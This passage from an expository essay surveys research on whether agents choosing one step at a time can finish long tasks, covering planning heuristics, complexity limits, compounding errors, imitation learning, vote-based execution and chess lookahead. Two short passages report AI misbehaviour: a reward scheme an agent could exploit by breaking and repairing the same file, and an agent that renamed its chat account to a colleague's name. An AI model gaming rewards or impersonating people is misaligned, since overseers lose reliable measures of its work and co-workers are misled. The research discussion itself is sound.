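Coverage has diminishing returns, because a test never adds more new lines to a collection after other tests have joined it. Mathematicians call such a measure submodular. In 1978 George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved that if returns diminish and adding an item never lowers the total, choosing k items greedily achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. At each step, adding all k items from the best set would close the remaining gap to the best total, so at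 least one of them would close at least 1/k of it. The greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps the gap is therefore at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best total, and this fraction is always below 1/e. Uriel Feige later proved that no fast method can guarantee a larger share on coverage problems unless P equals NP, so a quick lookahead would not raise the guarantee.

The tree with A and B has the opposite structure, since B is worth nothing by itself but M in combination with the right second choice. Work has increasing returns when several pieces are useless until the last one is in place, as in Schulman's example of the moon landing. The 63% guarantee does not apply to such work.

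Planning problems in the style of STRIPS, an early planner that describes actions by the facts they add and delete, rarely satisfy such conditions. Many fast planners still follow a score one step at a time. To score a state, they solve an easier version of the problem in which actions never delete facts, and count the actions in the solution. In this version, a truck that drives from one town to another is in both towns.

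Hoffmann (2011), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, uses an example in which a truck has to swap two parcels between two towns. The real plan takes six actions: load the first parcel, drive, unload it, load the second, drive back and unload. In the easier version the truck never has to drive back, so the score at the start is 5. Along the real plan the scores are 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. An agent that required every step to lower the score would stop after loading the first parcel, but one that looked two steps ahead would find that driving and then unloading lowers it.

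Hoffmann examined 30 standard test domains, including all those from the first four international planning competitions, and proved how this score behaves in each, assuming that the planner computes it exactly. A score can mislead a planner at a *dead end*, a state from which the goal can't be reached, or in a *local minimum*, a region where every way out looks worse than staying. In 24 of the 30 domains, the score identifies every dead end. In 17 of these 24, the number of steps needed to escape any local minimum doesn't grow with the size of the problem, and 13 of the 17 have no local minima at all. In 12 domains, the length of the flat stretches doesn't grow with the size of the problem either. In those 12, a planner that follows the score and searches a little whenever it stops improving needs time that grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

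This is good evidence that local choice with brief lookahead can finish long tasks, since the bound holds however long the delivery list becomes. However, computing the exact score is hard, although Hoffmann proved that the approximation in his planner FF detects exactly the same dead ends. The domains are tests designed for planners, so 12 out of 30 is not an estimate of how common easy problems are in ordinary work. The score is also a distance to a stated goal, so these planners represent the end goal at every step, even though they choose locally.

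### Dead ends and subgoals that interfere

Hoffmann divides problems into four classes, which are useful for thinking about irreversible steps. In the first, the agent can undo every action. In the second, some actions are permanent but none is fatal. In the third, the agent can make a fatal mistake, but its score becomes infinite as soon as it does. In the fourth, the agent can make a fatal mistake while its score still looks fine, and may take many more seemingly sensible steps before it gets stuck. An elevator problem belongs to the second class when passengers may ride freely, but to the fourth when there are rules about who may visit which floor and who must travel in which direction.

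Dead ends often come from limited supplies. In one of the test domains, trucks burn fuel that nobody can replace. If the score is calculated as if actions never delete anything, the fuel never runs out in that calculation, so the score may not reflect that a detour will strand the truck.

Subgoals can interfere even when every step is reversible. The standard example is the Sussman anomaly, which Gerald Sussman described in his doctoral research at MIT. Block C stands on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The goal has two parts, A on B and B on C, and the agent can move one uncovered block at a time.

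A planner that finishes one part before starting the other fails with either order. If it starts by getting A on B, it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then has to take A off again to put B on C. If it starts by putting B on C, it buries A under two blocks. The best plan mixes the two parts by moving C to the table, then putting B on C, then A on B.

The table gives two scores for each possible first move.

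| First move | Goal statements now true | Actions left if nothing ever became false |
|---|---|---|
| C to the table | 0 | 2 |
| B onto C | 1 | 3 |
| C onto B | 0 | 3 |

An agent that maximises the number of true goal statements puts B on C. It can then move only B, which would return the score to zero, so it is stuck at a local maximum after one move. An agent that minimises the second score moves C to the table. From there, putting B on C scores one and putting A on B scores two, so it puts B on C and finishes in three moves without writing a plan. The anomaly occurs with one score and one way of dividing up the work, and a slightly better score removes it.

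In *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* (1991), Gupta and Nau proved something similar for any number of blocks, if the goal specifies every block's place. Their simplest method puts every misplaced block on the table, then builds the goal stacks from the bottom up. It moves each misplaced block at most twice, and any plan must move it at least once, so the method's plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one.

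Gupta and Nau proved that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The difficulty comes from deadlocks. Suppose block a can't reach its final place until block d moves, and d can't reach its final place until a moves. One of them must be moved to the table first. If a also sits on a block that has to move before a can reach its final place, a must go to the table anyway, and putting d there too would waste a move. When many deadlocks overlap, always setting aside the block that resolves the most of them doesn't reliably give the shortest plan.

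An agent can stack blocks one step at a time if it only has to finish, but it may need a search if it has to finish in the fewest possible moves. For most real projects, finishing within twice the minimum number of moves would be an excellent result.

### Late rewards and hidden facts

When a reward arrives only at the end of a task, a greedy agent has no basis for choosing between the earlier steps. Suppose a task has 30 steps with two options each, and only one sequence of choices earns the reward. An agent that guesses has about a one in a billion (1 in 2³⁰) chance of earning the reward on each attempt, and an agent that learns from rewards can't start learning until it has received one.

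The usual remedy is to reward progress along the way, but a badly chosen measure of progress creates new ways to go wrong. If a scaffold rewards the agent for every test that starts to pass and takes nothing away when the test fails again, the agent can keep earning reward by breaking and repairing the same file. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ assigns a number to each state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Over a whole route, these additions cancel except for a term at the start and a vanishing one at the end, so detours earn no extra reward. If Φ equals V\*, the best action in each state scores zero and every worse action scores below zero, so greedy choice is optimal again.

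Penalizing each test that starts failing again removes the incentive to break things on purpose, but the failure count can still be misleading for a while. In the earlier migration example, one possible repair raised the number of failures from 900 to 915. That repair may be a mistake, or it may be the first half of a necessary change to a shared file. Some search methods, such as novelty search, ignore measures of progress for this reason.

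Hidden information is a separate problem, because Bellman's result about reacting only to the present requires the agent to see the whole state. Suppose a robot passes a sign that tells it which way to turn, then later reaches a junction that looks the same every time. If left and right are equally likely, a policy that uses only the current camera image will turn the correct way half the time, whatever it does at the junction, but one that stores the sign's direction in a single bit of memory can be correct every time.

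The theorem applies again if "state" means the whole history of what the agent has seen, or the probability of each possible true state given that history. But the number of possible histories doubles with every yes-or-no observation. Language-model agents come fairly close to meeting this condition, since the prompt usually contains a record of their work and they react to it. If the scaffold shortens the record and drops one early fact, the agent may be in the same position as the robot that can't remember the sign.

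When information is hidden, steps that make no direct progress can also be valuable. Running the tests before editing, or reading a file that may turn out to be irrelevant, leaves the program unchanged, so a score that measures visible progress ranks these steps below almost any edit. Agents trained on human examples may still take them out of habit, because competent programmers do.

### The cost of computing the right step

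If a good score exists but nobody knows it, the agent has to compute it, which can be extremely hard. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any solution is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time.

The proof that modest memory is enough shows why the search can take so long. A problem with n true-or-false statements has up to 2ⁿ states, so the shortest plan may be too long to write down. To find out whether a plan of about a million steps leads from one state to another, a program can try every possible state as a halfway point and check whether half a million steps are enough for each leg. It then splits those legs in the same way. Twenty halvings reduce them to single steps, and the program needs to store only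 a few states for each level. But it may have to try an astronomical number of halfway points.

The problem stays hard even under severe restrictions. It is still PSPACE-complete if every action has at most two effects and at most two preconditions, each requiring something to be true. If actions never delete anything, it is still NP-complete, because making one statement true can block an action that needs it to be false. It becomes easy if actions have no preconditions, or if each action changes only one statement and never requires anything to be false. Bylander points out that the results are the same for deliberative and reactive planners.

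Finding the first step of a shortest plan is about as hard as finding the whole plan. An agent that could always find that step quickly could take it, repeat the search from the new state, and so produce the whole plan. In the blocks world, this would be a fast way to find shortest plans, a problem Gupta and Nau showed to be NP-hard.

The computing might happen in advance instead. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed a program that starts from a goal and works out a reaction to every situation the robot might meet. The robot then looks up its situation and acts. Schoppers called this set of reactions a universal plan.

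Ginsberg objected in *Universal Planning* that the table would be far too large. A robot with n yes-or-no sensors can be in 2ⁿ situations, which is about a billion for 30 sensors. Even if the table only records whether to act in each situation, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible tables. A circuit with g logic gates can take only about 16ᵍ(g + n)²ᵍ forms, so there are as many circuits as tables only if g grows roughly as fast as 2ⁿ. Most tables therefore have no compact description, and compact approximations don't help either.

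Schoppers illustrated his idea with a baby who wanders among some blocks, knocking them down or moving them, and Ginsberg used the same example to argue against him. Suppose a person is trying to stack two of the blocks and the baby keeps moving the first one. After the second interruption, few people would just put the block back again. They might carry both blocks together, or lock the baby in the bathroom while they finish. The right reaction depends on many details, including whose baby it is, and Ginsberg saw no reason to expect a small table to cover them.

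Chapman replied that the argument is about arbitrary lookup tables, and that the same count would also imply that vision and business data processing are impossible. Real tasks have structure that a compact program can use. His block-stacking program, Blockhead, used a decision circuit of 152 gates to choose correctly in a world of 45 blocks with about 10⁵⁶ possible arrangements. It ignored almost everything and kept a few movable pointers on its picture of the table, such as one on the next letter to copy and one on the top of the growing stack. To clear a block, it moved whatever was on top to the table without identifying it.

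Blockhead is a strong counterexample to the view that many situations require many rules. But its pointers are a form of memory, and it was copying a finished stack that stayed in view, so the end goal was in its surroundings. Chapman also called it a trivial system for a trivial problem. Its success doesn't show that the baby problem is equally simple.

The two sides were closer than their titles suggest. Ginsberg didn't dispute that a system could prepare for all reasonably likely situations, provided that it replans in the others or remains permanently limited. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) presented stored reactions as a way to trade memory for speed, and Schoppers disliked both extremes. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) distinguishes plans that cover every situation from plans that store the results of earlier planning. The second kind is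 amortised planning.

Complexity theorists then replaced the counting argument with one that applies to structured problems. In *Near-Optimal Plans, Tractability, and Reactivity*, Selman (1994) proved that if reactive plans of moderate size could always reach the goal by a shortest route, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. The hierarchy is an infinite sequence of problem classes above P and NP, and most theorists would find its collapse almost as surprising as a proof that P equals NP.

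Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, found a limit even for plans that need not take the shortest route. They considered universal plans that reach the goal whenever it is reachable, choose each step quickly and take up little space. Any two of these properties are possible together. An enormous decision tree can store the right action for every state and look it up quickly, and a small but slow program can plan from scratch at each step and carry out only the first action. If a plan could have all three properties, the polynomial hierarchy would again collapse, because one such plan could solve every logic puzzle of a given size.

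Jonsson and colleagues also give a simple example of an agent that replans at every step and never finishes, even though each step begins a plan that would work. The goal is to switch on lamp p, and lamp q doesn't matter. When q is on, the agent plans to switch q off and then switch p on. When q is off, it plans to switch q on and then switch p on. If it carries out only the first step before replanning, it flips q forever. The agent would avoid this if it planned for the shortest route or remembered its plan from the previous step.

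These limits apply to a trained neural network, which has a fixed size and spends a limited time on each piece of text. They also apply to an agent that looks ahead for a limited time, so they aren't a reason to prefer lookahead over habit. They are a reason to prefer agents that can spend more computation on harder steps. Nils Nilsson, one of the designers of STRIPS, suggested a universal plan in which one of the available actions is to stop and plan. A language model that reasons at length before some steps but not others does much the same. The theorems describe how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, though, and don't give the size at which any particular network would fail.

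### How to tell which kind of job it is

Nobody has a formal description of most real jobs, and even with one it is difficult to tell whether taking the best-looking next step will fail. Hoffmann tried to build a program that would detect the easy classes from a domain's definition, and reports that it was not yet very successful. But each way of failing produces signs that people can look for.

Reversibility is the easiest to check. One can list the kinds of step a job involves and estimate how hard each would be to undo a week later. Programmers keep every earlier version of their files, so most edits in the migration belong to the first of Hoffmann's classes. Deleting customer records, publishing a release or emailing a client is permanent. Local choice can still work for a job with a few permanent steps if someone looks ahead before each one.

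Records of finished projects can help identify misleading scores. For the migration, one could take old projects of the same kind, plot the number of failing tests after each saved change, and find the longest stretch without improvement. If that stretch stays at three or four changes as projects grow from 50 files to 5,000, looking a few changes ahead should be enough. If it grows with the project, an agent that chooses each change by the test count will get stuck on large projects.

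To test for interference between repairs, an engineer could give two copies of the agent the same 50 failures in different random orders. If both end with about the same program after about the same effort, the failures are close to independent, like the pieces of Kirsh's jigsaw. Large differences would mean that early repairs limit later ones.

To test for hidden information, one can replace the worker halfway through with a newcomer who sees only the current files and test results. Information is hidden if the newcomer has to ask what the previous worker already tried, rather than carrying on at nearly the same speed. A newcomer would struggle with METR's typical long task, a debugging job that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Delayed reward can be measured by the time between a mistake and the first sign of it, which may be minutes in the migration and years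 in a business strategy.

The hardest dead ends to detect are those where everything looks normal to whoever is doing the task. Finished projects are a biased sample, since the ones that ran into such dead ends never finished. Abandoned projects and complete rewrites are better evidence, if anyone kept the records. Otherwise, the only way to find out is to plant such dead ends deliberately, as researchers did with language-model agents in 2026.

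## Whether small errors add up over a long chain of steps

Even in a job without dead ends or misleading scores, an agent can fail because it sometimes gets an easy step wrong. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the job. The chance that it gets all n steps right is

P(success) = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 10-step job about 90% of the time, a 100-step job about 37% of the time and a 1,000-step job about 0.004% of the time.

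*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves this formula for length, under assumptions similar to those the AI researcher Yann LeCun used. An agent with accuracy p at each step can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s of success. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%, so cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the agent handle a task about ten times as long.

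METR estimates that agents now have an even chance of completing tasks that take people about a week. If such a task takes 5,000 steps, the formula implies that agents make only about one mistake every 7,000 steps. They make mistakes far more often than that, so the formula must leave something out. It assumes that a mistake is equally likely whatever happened earlier, and that the agent never repairs one.

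### Mistakes that spread and mistakes that agents repair

Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needs no planning. They gave a model a list pairing five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Most models got the first turn right nearly every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

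The accuracy of single turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns in the prompt. Accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start even when the record contained no errors, and it fell much further as they planted more errors. They suspect that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of errors with more errors. Larger models had the same weakness, so for models that don't reason before answering, pⁿ overestimates the chance of getting every step right. Models that do reason first largely escaped the problem, and in 2025 GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 of these steps in one answer.

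The formula is too pessimistic because it assumes that agents never repair mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model of an agent that is on track, off track or permanently failed. At each step, an agent on track has a 3% chance of going off track, and an agent off track has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If it can never get back on track, it has about a 10% chance of surviving 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance per step of getting back, that rises to about 60%. These rates are only illustrative, but agents that make mistakes at the same rate can do much better or worse depending on how quickly they repair them.

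In the date-library migration, a bad edit usually breaks a test, and the agent can read the error and undo the edit. If the agent is right 99% of the time on each attempt, then three independent attempts and a reliable check raise its accuracy per step to 99.9999%, and it completes a 1,000-step job 99.9% of the time. The check only has to test whether a step is correct, not whether the program is finished, so an agent can repair many mistakes without a represented end goal.

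Real attempts aren't independent, however, because a failed attempt usually stays in the prompt. In the model in *Why Retrying Fails* (2026), an agent makes more errors right after a failed attempt. Suppose a job needs 20 tool calls in a row, and the error rate per call is 2% at first but 5% after a failure. The first attempt succeeds 67% of the time and each later one only 36%. At least one of three attempts then succeeds 86% of the time, compared with 96% if they were independent. One remedy is to return to an earlier state of the work, before the mistake. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a tool that lets an agent do this, and reports higher success rates on long tasks with several models and scaffolds.

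Repair also depends on evidence from outside the model that it made a mistake. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that models asked to correct their own reasoning without an outside check don't reliably become more accurate and sometimes get worse. A badly formed command produces an error message, but a well-formed command that does the wrong thing runs without one. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) therefore reports separate recovery rates for these two kinds of mistake.

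Agents can also ignore contrary evidence. In one run Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner," sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues had copies of Anthropic's Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs. The first mistake typically came less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover, but it does show that having contrary evidence doesn't guarantee that agents will correct a mistake.

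### Copying a demonstrator

In a system that learned by imitation, one mistake can lead to another. For example, good drivers stay in their lane, so recordings of them contain few examples of steering back from the edge of the road. When a network trained on those recordings drifts toward the edge, the images it receives are unlike those it learned from, so it is more likely to steer badly and drift further.

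Suppose a system trained to copy a demonstrator picks a different action with probability ε in situations the demonstrator meets. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the number of mistakes it makes over T steps can grow in proportion to T²ε, rather than Tε.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal reason why mistakes can grow faster than the length of a task. If a copy has a chance ε of making its first mistake at each step, the chance that this mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. In a task of T steps, a copy that never recovers then gets the remaining T − t + 1 steps wrong. With ε = 0.001, it makes about 5 mistakes on average in 100 steps and 19 in 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes. A copy that recovered immediately would average 0.1 and 0.2 mistakes.

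Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to let the demonstrator act at first and gradually hand over control to the copy, so that the copy learns in situations its own actions lead to. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) turned this into a simpler method called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). The researchers train a copy on the demonstrations, let it act, and record the situations it gets into. The demonstrator then says what to do in each one. The researchers add these answers to the training data, train a new copy on all of it, and repeat.

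DAgger was tested on a kart-racing game with a human demonstrator and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the demonstrator. The Mario player chose each move from the current image but learned by copying a program that could plan ahead, which made this a case of amortised planning. DAgger remains a standard method in robotics, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026).

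With DAgger, the copy's mistakes add at most about uTε to its total loss, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the added loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If one wrong action can ruin the whole task, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of the task's length. Asking the demonstrator therefore helps most with tasks where few mistakes are irreversible.

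*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions, no method can avoid the squared growth, even if it may ask the demonstrator for help. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found assumptions under which plain imitation avoids it:

- Training penalises the copy by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the demonstrator's action, as language-model training does.
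- The demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation.
- The policies that the copy could learn include the demonstrator's own.
- The copy uses the same parameters at every step, not a separate rule for each.

If these hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ the copy's expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

8R · ln(2N/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward, N is the number of policies the copy could learn and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task doesn't appear. Suppose a finished job earns 1 and an unfinished one earns nothing. With a million possible policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the copy finishes at most 1.4 percentage points less often than the demonstrator, whether the job takes 100 steps or 10,000.

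The proof bounds the chance that the copy departs at least once in a run from what the demonstrator would do. Until the first departure, the copy and the demonstrator face the same situations, so this chance is the same whichever of them is acting. Foster and colleagues show that it falls as the number of demonstrations rises and doesn't depend on how long they are. Ross and Bagnell's result still holds for a fixed ε, but under these assumptions ε shrinks as the task gets longer, since a longer demonstration contains more evidence about the same rule.

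In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the gap between the copy and the demonstrator didn't grow as runs got longer. It did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer strings require a more complex policy.

Language models meet the first and last assumptions but not the other two. The people who wrote their training text made different choices in similar situations. Foster and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator's choices vary and every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the chain's length, even if the copy can query the demonstrator. No model can represent all those writers exactly, either. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the copy can't represent the demonstrator, errors can again grow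 with length, and that changing how training scores each step can't fully prevent this.

The theory therefore gives no general reason why imitation must fail on long tasks, but it doesn't guarantee that a language model will succeed. Reinforcement learning shares one advantage with DAgger, which is that the agent learns in situations its own mistakes create.

### A million moves without an error

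An agent can also reduce errors by taking several votes on every step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* on the Tower of Hanoi, the disk puzzle that Vera and Simon's two programs solved. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. According to *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary by Cognizant, the company behind the work, earlier reasoning models failed completely beyond about eight disks. At 99% accuracy per move, the chance of solving 20 disks without an error is less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁰⁰.

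The MAKER system made separate calls to a language model for every move. The model, GPT-4.1 mini, is small and doesn't reason at length before answering. Each answer gave a move and the resulting position of the disks, which the program passed to the next call. No call received the whole record of earlier moves, so old mistakes couldn't build up in the prompt.

For each move, the program collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right answer wins with probability

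P(correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, the program picks a wrong move about once in a million decisions. Since the puzzle takes slightly more than a million moves, the chance of a perfect run is only about 34%. A lead of four votes raises it to about 99%. The required lead grows slowly with the length of the puzzle, so a puzzle a thousand times as long would need a lead only one or two votes larger.

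Voting is affordable because each call makes a single move. If one call had to make 1,000 moves, two calls would rarely produce the same correct list. Voting would then cost more than 10,000 times as much at p = 0.99, according to Meyerson and colleagues' formulas.

The model made an error in about one in a thousand normal-length answers, and the researchers chose a lead of three votes. They also discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens (short pieces of text) or in the wrong format, because such answers were often confused. MAKER then made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

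Move 10,241 took 18 votes. Some of the answers came from reading a peg's list of disks from the wrong end, which put disk 14 on top instead of disk 2. Votes on the same move are therefore not always independent. If most answers to that prompt had shared the misreading, further votes would have made the mistake more certain.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle. Their run is strong evidence only that a chain of a million language-model calls can be reliable when each step has one right answer that the model usually finds.

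### What each agent was told

Every prompt included the rule for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the agent had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk in place. The rule determines every move, so the agents didn't need to look ahead or make their own plan.

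The prompt also stated the end goal of getting the whole stack to the third peg, but the rule doesn't use it. Meyerson and colleagues note that their rule works for any even number of disks. With 21 disks, the same clockwise moves would take the stack to the middle peg, whatever the prompt said. The people who chose the rule had therefore already chosen the destination, and they had also fixed the number of moves in advance, so no agent had to recognise that the puzzle was finished. MAKER is a clear case of a very long task completed by local step choice, because all the planning came before the first move.

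Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, which includes finding a strategy, from execution, and say they tested only execution. They report that models asked to solve the puzzle without being given a strategy most often suggest this same rule, but the puzzle is old and the rule is well known. In a small further experiment on multiplication, some agents split each problem into two simpler ones, and others voted on the proposed splits. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is a promising start, although breaking up long multiplication is a method taught in school.

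MAKER solves the problem of carrying out a chain of steps reliably, but not the separate problem of finding the right chain. Its voting method is also hard to apply to finding the chain. Two agents might divide the migration into different but equally good steps, and their votes wouldn't match. If most agents preferred to write a wrapper that imitates the old library, the vote would reliably choose the wrapper.

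## Whether planning is hidden inside the choice of a step

In the million-move Tower of Hanoi run, people did the planning beforehand by choosing a rule that determined every move. Training can have the same effect on a neural network without anyone writing a rule. A network that outputs one step at a time may retrieve the results of lookahead stored during training, or it may work out where a step leads while computing that step. These two possibilities are hard to tell apart from the network's outputs alone.

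### Storing lookahead in a policy

One way to get amortised planning is to run a planner on many situations and train a network to predict its answers. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) did this with chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took the positions from 10 million games that people played on the website Lichess. For each legal move in each position, the chess engine Stockfish 16 searched ahead for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

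The researchers then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict these scores. During a game, the network scores every legal move and the program plays the one with the highest score. This choice is greedy, but the scores already account for the rest of the game, so by Bellman's result it gives perfect play if the scores are exact.

The largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, almost as many as DeepMind's AlphaZero solved with search. Memorization can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data. But Stockfish itself solved 99.8%, and its rating against other programs was 2713, compared with the network's 2299. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a larger network would close the gap.

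Small networks trained to copy Stockfish's top move solved 65.7% of the puzzles, against 83.3% for small networks trained to predict its scores. Most of the difference seems to come from the amount of data, since each position provides only one move to copy but about 30 scores.

The chess network's oddest failures came in winning positions. Stockfish's scores gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, however long it took. In one game, a small version of the network could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a line that took five, because both had the top score. It also had no memory of its earlier moves, so it could switch to a different winning line each turn and end up with a draw. The researchers addressed this by letting Stockfish choose whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%. Scores that fell slightly with each extra move would also have separated the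 two lines. Stored lookahead can replace planning only if it preserves the distinctions that later steps depend on.

### What a broadly capable agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals in an environment must have learned to predict that environment, whether or not anyone built a world model into it. This limits Brooks's claim that a robot needs no stored model because the world is its own best model.

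The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal, which is either a list of subgoals to achieve in order, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such lists. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest list. A failure rate of δ means that, on every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

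Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some particular next state. Someone who can only observe which actions the agent picks for different goals can then calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose P is 0.5 and the agent is as good as possible at goals of depth 51, so δ is 0. The error is then at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1, so the estimate lies between 0.4 and 0.6. At depth 5,001 the error is at most 0.01. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one at that depth gives an estimate within about 0.03. So even an agent that usually fails at long goals needs accurate knowledge to succeed as often as it does.

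The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose an elevator button works on 30% of presses. The agent must press it 100 times, and its goal is met if it bets correctly on whether the button will work more than r times or at most r times. Its first action commits it to one of the two bets. If r is 10, a competent agent bets on more than r, and if r is 50, it bets on at most r. As the researcher raises r, the agent switches bets at about 30, so the researcher can estimate the button's success rate from the switching point. A less competent agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact.

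In a companion theorem, Richens and colleagues consider purely myopic agents, which aim only at what happens immediately after their first action. They prove that even a perfect myopic agent's choices reveal nothing about the probabilities, because the agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. It presses button A rather than button B whether they work 90% and 20% of the time or 51% and 50%.

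*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments whose state is partly hidden. For random agents, δ has to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the environment. The error bound is also somewhat looser. With P at 0.5 and a perfect agent at depth 101, it is about 0.11, compared with 0.07 in the original theorem.

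The result for hidden states is weaker than it sounds. The goals refer to the true states, which the agent may be unable to see, so it can achieve a goal without noticing. There is also no time limit, so after placing its bet the agent can wander at random until it has met the conditions. It has to know the odds to bet well, but it doesn't have to find its way through an environment it can't see. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

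These theorems support the case for outcome-guided search less than the title *General agents contain world models* might suggest, because they concern agents that can achieve many different goals. The date-library migration is a single goal, and an agent could finish it without being able to achieve much else in the same environment. An agent doesn't have to succeed at every goal for the result to hold, though. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues could still recover a fairly accurate world model from the choices of trained agents that failed completely at some goals.

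Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table listing the best action for every history and every goal would satisfy the theorem, although it would only look up actions. The theorem also doesn't imply a lasting aim. It assumes an agent that pursues whatever goal it receives, and an agent that dropped each goal as soon as the next one arrived would qualify. Christiano thought a harmless system might respond this way if someone changed its instruction from X to Y. The theorem therefore supports the claim that broad skill at long tasks requires knowledge of consequences, but gives no reason to think that it requires wants that last beyond the task.

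### Lookahead in a chess network

To find out whether a network uses the information it contains to plan, researchers have to look inside it. One of the best-studied examples is the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible lines of play. The network learns to predict which moves the search will favour, so it is another case of amortised planning. It plays strongly even without the search.

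*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines about 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve in a single pass but a smaller version of it could not. In one, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn captures it, and then checkmates with a rook. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test which squares affected its choice. To do this, they changed the board slightly so that the best move was different, ran the network on both boards, and copied one square's activations from the altered run into the original one.

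The square where the rook would land was unusually important, although the rook would not move there until two turns later, counting the opponent's reply. On average, copying that square's activations had an effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the squares directly involved in the first move or the change to the board, the most sensitive other square had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

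The researchers also found a connection that carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first one. They set it to zero, which changes one of about 1.5 million such numbers. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18% in the probability the network gives the correct move. A probe could also read the player's second move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

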